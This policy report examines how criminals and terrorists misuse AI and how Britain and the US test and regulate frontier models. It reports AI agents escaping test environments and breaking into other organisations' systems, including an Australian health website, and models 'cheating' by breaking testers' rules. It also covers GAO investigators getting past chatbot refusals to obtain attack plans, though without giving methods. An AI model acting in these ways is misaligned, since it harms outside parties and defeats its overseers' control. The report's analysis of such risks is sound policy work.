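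Developers of hosted models can watch some intrusions as they happen. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic gave that campaign 100, the maximum score on its risk scale, even though the attackers did not use an exceptional number of techniques. They stood out because they had built software around the model that let it chain the stages of an attack together on its own. Anthropic therefore expects requests for particular techniques to become a poorer guide to who is dangerous. Its reports cover only the users it caught on its own platform, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines does not appear in any developer's records.

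The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows how little a government may know about a cyberattack in the first week. Staff detected it on the night of 26 November 2026, and the department took a range of services offline as a precaution. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that pension and benefit payments continued and that the department had found no evidence that personal details were at risk. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that Burnham based his statement that AI had enabled the attack on the speed and nature of the activity. The government has named neither the attacker nor the tools, and speed is suggestive at best, because hackers have used automated tools for decades.

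Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. His statement implies very fast growth but not necessarily a sudden jump, because reports that doubled every month from May would also fit it (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 add up to 63, and November would bring 64).

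Since September, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks by people who connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan steps, examine the results and adapt. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the agency said that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new and that the tools gave them no capability that ordinary attackers lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

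By letting criminals make more attempts, AI can help them do great damage even without uplift in the usual sense of making each attempt more likely to succeed. A gang that makes 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate would achieve 20 break-ins. If AI let it make 10,000 attempts at the same rate, it would achieve 200. A trial that compared success per attempt with and without the model would show no difference.

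### Tests of safeguards

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users to test four of the most popular chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The GAO published the results on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

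Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first, but the investigators got around the refusals and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports. The GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan or how the investigators bypassed the safeguards.

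The GAO called the plans "largely viable". Its own Kevin Walsh said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that outside experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. Walsh also described the two chatbots that designed explosives as "free of hallucinations", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). That can only apply to the devices, because one plan set a date that matched no scheduled event, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes, and only the bombing plans gave exact dates. Other answers contained inaccurate maps or missed physical barriers.

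The GAO ran only one test per chatbot, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing companies. More importantly, no investigators attempted the same task without a chatbot, and those who had one also drew on outside sources and their own professional experience when they assembled the plans. When Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over a web search, the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The suggestion in press coverage that the chatbots did weeks or months of work in hours is therefore not based on any measurement. The GAO established that the safeguards failed against determined and experienced people and that much of the output was accurate, but it did not establish that the chatbots made those people more capable than they would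 have been without them.

OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often and offered safer alternatives. This is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a live attempt because a person who is refused can change the question. Monitoring also came late in at least one case, when a company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended.

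Tech Against Terrorism ran a much larger but shallower test for the first edition of its benchmark, putting almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models with no follow-up after a refusal. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied everything the user asked for, so a grader who read only the first line would have counted 72 per cent as safe.

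For the second edition, in October 2026, the group tested 162 models with 627 questions. Of the 134 models it ranked, only two passed, both from Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Twenty-four gave a complete answer to a user who had said he was a terrorist and meant to cause mass harm.

These percentages count a little-used copy of an open-weight model as much as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so they don't measure what people typically experience. The worst results came from copies whose safeguards somebody had removed. In the first edition, two such copies complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Such copies are easy to find. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, put the number on Hugging Face at 15,000 in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The GAO's success with a version of Claude also suggests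 that a model that scores well on single questions may still comply after hours of persistent attempts.

### Tests of capability and uplift

A safeguard matters only if the model could do something dangerous without it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models are rapidly getting better at hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Anadolu reports that by June 2026 AISI had found some cyber capabilities doubling about every eight months.

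In summer 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights the company Moonshot published on 27 July. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. A simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. Even so, a model that gets halfway through an attack unaided could considerably help someone who knows how to finish it.

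In AISI's December report, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of chemistry and biology knowledge and helped non-experts with laboratory work. Uplift trials are needed to show whether such knowledge makes people more dangerous.

In an early test in January 2024, the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams role-playing attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. According to Longterm Wiki, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few teams, the test could have detected only a very large effect, and the models were far weaker than today's.

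The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is much better evidence. Among its 153 participants, 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, including cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet-only group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

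Both sides can cite this result. Most novices failed the full sequence whatever help they had, which supports the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier. But a factor of 1.4 would still matter if many people were trying, and the trial did not test models later than mid-2025. The Singapore Consensus recorded that several developers can no longer rule out high biological risk on the basis of their own evaluations. This does not establish that the risk is high, and no trial has yet shown a large effect on novices in a laboratory.

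### Forecasts

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that models able to support very advanced cyberattacks might be only months away, Anadolu reported. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, apparently the text of that warning, urges leaders to get basic security right and act quickly, but does not ask for limits on models. The NCSC's account of the autumn supports the agencies' concern about speed and scale. It gives less support to their concern about sophistication, because the attackers used familiar techniques to exploit old weaknesses.

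In its November warning about critical infrastructure, the NCSC judged that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" conventionally means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. The forecast requires only that AI feature in the attack, so if most criminals are using AI to write malware by then, it could come true through an attack that would have happened anyway. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC said that poor cyber security would almost certainly give criminals and states more opportunity to misuse AI.

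On 15 October, the Belfer Center published a study of how a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen. Casper, a co-author, explained that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, thresholds taken from frontier AI laws. The Red Fort bombing killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20, and on those figures it would not count as major.

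The paper makes nine predictions about the form such an attack would take. It predicts that the attack would involve cyber, biological or chemical means, and that the attackers would use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, because a developer that uses every available defence can make its closed model hard to misuse. Asked about timing, Casper said there were "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now".

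Most of these predictions can be refuted only by an attack that takes a different form, so a few years without an attack would not disprove them. Casper also said that an open-weight model might match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which can be checked much sooner. Juelich also co-wrote the paper, so its forecasts and her fieldwork are not fully independent evidence. The GAO's results complicate the prediction about closed models. The four companies it tested are among the best-resourced in the world, yet within a day the GAO got their consumer products to help with conventional attacks.

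### The sceptical case and the replies

Sceptics accept most of these facts but doubt that they amount to a new kind of threat. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* summarises an article which argues that AI can make terrorists more efficient, but that there is little evidence it significantly improves their operational capability. Terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

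In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian also expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They found that firearms, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, as reported in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Groups under pressure also have little time to experiment, and experiments expose them to surveillance.

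But chatbots are also cheap and easy to use, so the same preferences would lead terrorists towards them. They can also help with the simple weapons terrorists already favour, as Boko Haram's former members described. Like the head of MI5, Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, sees capability rather than motive as the main limit on mass-casualty attacks. If so, many small gains could eventually matter. In the longer text by Juelich carried by Homeland Security Newswire, former members credit AI with an important part in learning to weaponise drones, though she acknowledges that no case has yet reached the mass-casualty threshold. AI's effect on conventional violence so far is probably best described as "cumulative", though such an effect can still kill people.

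Attackers also have to obtain materials, assemble the device and avoid arrest, and each step gives the police a chance to stop them. Walsh himself pointed out that a chatbot cannot go to the shop for you, and the GAO accepted that success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied. This objection is strong for bombs and stronger for pathogens, where most novices in the laboratory trial failed. It is much weaker for hacking, where the model can carry out the attack as well as plan it. AI can also do other software work for armed groups. Juelich cites the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who used an AI coding tool instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

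Rising reports may partly reflect closer attention. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis by *TIME* in which malicious uses of AI grew eightfold from 2022, while journalists and researchers also became far more interested in the subject. The NCSC's November figure has the same weakness because it is a count of reports, and an organisation that has just read official guidance on AI-assisted attacks is more likely to recognise one. For attention alone to explain the figure, though, victims would have to be recognising and reporting such attacks at six times the average rate of the previous half-year. Counts can also be too low, because court cases appear months or years after the conduct and private use of an open-weight model may leave no trace. Several intrusions by AI agents acting without authorisation came to light during 2026, and it is unclear how officials classify them.

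Defenders can also use the same models. The NCSC and Britain's technology department are building a "Cyber Shield" that will use frontier AI to find and respond to threats across the country, according to Futurescot. Owners can use a model to find flaws in their systems before attackers do. Whether this favours defence depends on how quickly people act on what they learn. The weaknesses in the autumn attacks were old, so the victims could have fixed many of them without AI, and a better scanner does not help an organisation that doesn't read its warnings. AI offers less direct protection against bombs and pathogens. Intelligence agencies use it to search data for signs of a plot, but Byman and Subrahmanian warn of mistakes and of harm to privacy and civil liberties.

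The ratings below concern the evidence that AI has increased each harm so far. They do not measure severity.

| Harm | Recorded use | Evidence that AI made a difference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Established, including very large thefts | Clear for deepfakes; unclear for ordinary scams | Moderate to strong |
| Child sexual abuse material | Convictions; thousands of videos found in 2025 | Direct, since the model makes the illegal image | Strong |
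| Cyberattack | Extortion and espionage cases; sharp rise in reports to the NCSC | Rapid gains in AISI's tests; attacks are faster and cheaper, but mostly exploit old weaknesses | Moderate to strong |
| Planning of conventional attacks | Boko Haram interviews; about 30 cases elsewhere | Testimony, and a GAO test with no comparison group | Strong for use, weak to moderate for effect |
| CBRN weapons | Interest among terrorists; no known mass-casualty attack with AI | High scores on knowledge tests; small and uncertain effect in the laboratory trial | Weak |

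## The United Kingdom: government testing by agreement with companies

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before their public release under voluntary agreements with developers, most of them American. No law requires companies to provide models or act on AISI's findings. In 2026 the US government interrupted AISI's access, and members of both Houses of Parliament pressed for a law.

### One model, from access to release

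In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Fable 5, which had similar capabilities but also safeguards against cyber misuse that made it suitable for the public, SC Media reported. AISI had seen both models, and a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

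AISI's staff measure a model's capability, as in the simulated network attack they set Kimi K3, and try to get past its safeguards. Both kinds of test are relevant to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Staff also look for what AISI calls "cheating", when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks a rule the testers gave it. These tests mainly concern loss of control. According to Mondaq (2026), AISI's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

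AISI then shares the results with the company, which can fix the problems. Some evidence suggests this helps. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but Computer Weekly reported that AISI also saw great progress, including in how long it took to find a bypass. Not all of this progress is due to AISI, since developers also test their own safeguards.

The company decides whether to release the model. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people make CBRN weapons. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the Procurement Act 2023 can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector and that other laws protect against chemical and biological incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). None of these laws would stop a company from offering the model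 outside the public sector.

AISI publishes some of its findings. After Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations, AISI described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 on its blog. But the government does not say which models AISI has received. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" when asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their latest models before release, citing commercial and security sensitivities. In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked the government to name developers that withheld their models, as part of the inquiry *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Without such a list, when AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether AISI found nothing, the company fixed the problem, or AISI never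 saw the model.

Even so, AISI's coverage is fairly broad. Narayan told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. It can also examine an open-weight model without anyone's agreement once the weights are public, but by then AISI can only use what it finds to warn defenders.

### Staff, money and partners

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government broke up that department in 2026, and it is now in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that, besides the extra £120 million for AISI, the autumn 2026 Budget included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats and track their spread. The lab could be useful even if an attacker had used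 a model that no British official had tested.

AISI's partners supply knowledge that a team of AI researchers would lack. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, works with AISI on "dual-use" science, meaning knowledge useful for weapons as well as for medicine or industry. Testers need a weapons scientist to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a toxin would work. The NCSC contributes expertise on hacking.

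The Home Office works with the criminal misuse team, which Peter Kyle set up when he renamed the institute in February 2025. Kyle asked the team to research "a range of crime and security issues", and Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists AI-made child sexual abuse images among the team's first subjects. Few of the team's findings are public, so outsiders can't judge whether its work has led any company to change a model.

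AISI's access to unreleased frontier models is of little use against abuse images, because offenders can make them with much weaker generators. The government turned to criminal law against such images. The team is better placed to study fraud or extortion that relies on a leading company's model, because AISI can ask that company for changes.

### Regulation at the point of use

No British statute deals specifically with frontier AI. The government's position, which Narayan repeated in February 2026, is that the bodies that already oversee each field should regulate "the vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. The data protection regulator, for example, was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

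This works when the user answers to a regulator. A bank that uses a biased lending model can be fined or lose its licence, but a ransomware gang has no regulator. Against criminals and terrorists, the UK therefore relies on the police, the victim's defences and safeguards that developers choose to adopt. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised a related objection in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee said that existing laws leave responsibility with those who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators can neither test a system before release nor block it.

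Ministers defend the approach as flexible. Narayan told the same committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the direction AI is likely to take, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. He wants regulation to adapt over time, partly through an "AI Growth Lab" where firms could try out products under modified rules and close supervision. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he has also said that AI laws should balance growth and safety and remain adaptable.

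The Ada Lovelace Institute has described the government's approach as "chronically insufficient" and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", criticisms that a member of the Lords quoted in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Public opinion is a reason to act, but it doesn't show that a particular law would work. The need for flexibility is a strong argument against fixing technical thresholds in statute, since a figure for computing power or a list of banned capabilities may be out of date within a year. It is a much weaker argument against a simple power to demand access to a model or delay its release, because that power need not mention any particular technology.

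### The bill that has not arrived

The new Labour government set out its plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech of July 2024. It said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not include an AI bill. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, notes that the government also promised, in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make AISI a statutory body.

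The bill was then delayed. According to UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the consultation had reportedly been pushed into the new year and that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. When Narayan first became a junior minister in 2025, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still described an AI bill as forthcoming.

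By 2026 ministers were talking less about the bill and more about evidence. In April a parliamentarian asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. In May an MP asked in the Commons whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, noting that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release. The minister mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief.

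The break-in at Hugging Face in July increased the pressure. In August Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force pre-release testing if it seemed likely to help, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism. At Labour's conference he ruled out legislating for its own sake, and on 12 October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". These statements are compatible, but in none of them did he say what would make a law necessary. On 30 November Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, he also offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

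### How the United States interrupted testing

In August Narayan called Britain's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. Within weeks AISI had lost access to some of the most important models. The known American restrictions of 2026 differ in date, legal force and cause, though press reports often treat them as a single policy.

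- **June.** The US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals, wherever they were. It cited national security and a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, saying this was the only way to comply. The order was a temporary export control, and it came after AISI had received the models for testing.
- **1 September.** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first of its models that the institute had missed before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model.
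- **Late September.** After OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models on the 22nd, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The September restriction fairly clearly resulted from a request by the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as adding that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, unless American officials had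 already finished with it.

It is less clear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests it was following the White House request, but Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treats the two September episodes as separate setbacks for AISI, which is the safer reading.

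On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal of the American policy and reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. But the September request, as reported, concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not by itself prove that AISI had regained access to theirs. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

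A British law on access would solve only part of this problem. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it can't make an American company defy the US government. A company facing conflicting demands from the two countries would probably not offer the model in Britain. British hospitals and banks then couldn't use it to strengthen their defences, while a criminal might still get access through an account registered elsewhere.

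Narayan's longer-term answer is to increase Britain's bargaining power. In July, he described a plan to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry: buy enough foreign chips now, spread purchases across suppliers, and build British strength in fields such as chip design and drug discovery. He did not propose spending heavily on a British frontier language model. If the plan works, Britain will have more to offer in negotiations, but AISI will still be testing other countries' models.

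### The October measures and the cyber bill

Britain can take most of the measures Narayan announced on 12 October without a developer's consent. He and two other ministers will lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

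Infosecurity Magazine reports that a central monitoring service helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If officials find ten weaknesses a day, the faster fixes reduce the number open at any moment from about 500 to 80.

Narayan also asked AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, which now handles cyber policy, to work out how to contain incidents involving autonomous agents. He had in mind a recent case in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, and he said a breach of Britain's defences was "likely, if not inevitable". LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he promised to go further than Britain's allies where public safety required it.

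The main legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025 and is now in the Lords. It would place duties on organisations that attackers target and on their suppliers. Medium and large IT providers would have to meet security requirements and report significant incidents promptly. Regulators could designate critical suppliers, and serious breaches would bring fines linked to turnover. Ministers could order a hospital trust or water company to isolate a high-risk system when national security was at stake.

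DSIT's *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks* puts the average cost of a significant attack at over £190,000 and the total at about £14.7 billion a year, which implies roughly 77,000 such attacks. Preventing one in a hundred would save about £147 million a year, before subtracting the cost of complying with the bill. The bill could prevent that many even if every attacker used an open-weight model.

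In October Narayan said the government would amend the bill to address loss of control and AI-driven risks to essential services. The amendments would include ways to identify, report and review serious incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security firm Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that the value of mandatory reporting would depend on who had to report and what counted as an incident. He also wants organisations to monitor agents as they run, because the Australian breach took months to detect and disclose.

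Some members of the House of Lords want the government to go further. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt has proposed a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Other amendments would let ministers shut down a data centre or AI system in an emergency. The Cabinet Office rejected this "kill switch", saying that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent misuse elsewhere. That is a good answer if a gang is running a model abroad, but a poor one if a runaway agent is operating from a British data centre, which is when a switch would be most useful.

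The National Cyber Action Plan is meant to bring the wider defensive work together. In April the UK Government (2026) promised it for the summer, and in October Narayan said it would appear "soon". It is now due on 9 December.

### The select committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wants to go beyond defending the targets. Its report *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, summarised by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each developer sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, so one company might release a model that another would hold back. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties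 that discourage staff from speaking up.

The committee lists ten weaknesses. Only some are specifically about misuse, but fixing most of them would affect what a criminal or terrorist could do.

| Weakness | What closing it could do about misuse |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Settle in advance how much help with a weapon is too much |
| No statutory power to access models | Let officials test a model that its developer would rather withhold |
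| No independent verification of safety claims | Check that refusals and account controls work as the developer says |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Little, beyond making models harder to steal; mainly concerns loss of control |
| No mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before high-risk deployment | Find dangerous help with weapons or hacking before customers do |
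| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Alert the authorities to abuse that only the developer can see |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Hold back a model until its safeguards improve |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Restrict dangerous open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Give developers a financial reason to take care, if victims can prove the model's part in the harm |
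| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Help staff to expose safeguards that a company knows are failing |

Of the weaknesses listed, irreversible release is the most closely tied to misuse. Separately, the committee asks ministers to make sure suitable criminal offences cover harmful misuse and activities that enable it.

The committee proposes a regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the new rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to support its safety claims for Mythos 5 with evidence, and a serious warning from AISI could have led to a delay.

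These powers could go to AISI or to a separate regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI should be an independent technical body and not a regulator, while ControlAI proposed turning AISI into a regulator with the power to license developers. Companies are likely to be more open with researchers who cannot punish them, which favours separation. But a separate regulator without its own experts would depend on AISI for evidence, so AISI would have to answer to Parliament for its work. AISI's record of doing so is mixed. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

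The regulator would have most influence over companies that want British customers, but could do little about a developer abroad that publishes model weights for anyone to download. The committee therefore asks ministers to set out within three months what they want from Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on high-risk releases and an assessment of treaty options. It adds that these negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

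### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also presented the much more drastic Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. It would also require "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, to be monitored and restricted.

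The bill is based on concern about loss of control. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. A model that coached a terrorist through making a nerve agent would fall outside this definition, even if many people died, unless it could also defeat the authorities in one of these ways. But the definition would cover a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile state as well as one that obeyed nobody, because it does not depend on who directs the system.

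The choice of a ban reflects the danger Sobel has in mind, a system able to outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it. Supporters of a ban doubt that any safeguard would hold against such a system. Sobel told MPs that AI systems will never again be as weak or as dependent on people as they are now, which is an argument for acting before one exists. With misuse, a developer can often keep most of a model's benefits by refusing certain requests and checking who is asking, so it makes sense for a regulator to delay a release until those safeguards work. Even a ban that worked perfectly would not stop fraudsters and hackers from using the models they already have.

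Narayan says Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstates the law. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed, and using unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright is also a weak defence against models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

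Sobel's ban has a similar limit. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* aims to prevent superintelligence "within the United Kingdom", where no company is close to building it. Private members' bills also rarely become law without government support. Any effect on the companies in California and China that might build such a system would probably come through the international prohibition that the bill also asks ministers to pursue.

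## The United States: federal review and control of model releases

Most of the companies that might one day build what Alex Sobel wants to ban are American. The US government can put far more pressure on them than Britain can, as it did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Yet no federal law gives an agency the job of approving AI models, and President Trump's order on frontier models rules out using the order to create a licence. His administration relies on voluntary reviews, export controls it can impose at short notice and, since September, six companies' promises to check their own systems.

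### From the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first federal policy on frontier models and covered both misuse and loss of control. It placed duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

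Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers had to report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need the government's permission to release a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

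Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, gave federal agencies over 100 directives, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. The administration would use the tools it had to stop government from slowing AI down, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, but it also supported better ways to evaluate AI systems.

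National security testing continued after the change of president. The plan assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to examine frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks in partnership with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the government. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

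### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump called off a first signing of his frontier AI order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed it on 2 June. In section 1 of the text published by the White House, he credits American talent and light regulation for the country's lead in AI, then says that advanced capabilities raise new national security considerations. The dangers he names there are external threats and theft by adversaries. He does not address criminals until section 4, which covers prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

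In section 2, Trump gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily share the work of finding, confirming and patching software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Like Britain's cyber bill, these measures would offer some protection even against a gang running an open-weight model.

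Section 3 sets up the review of new models, which works in five steps.

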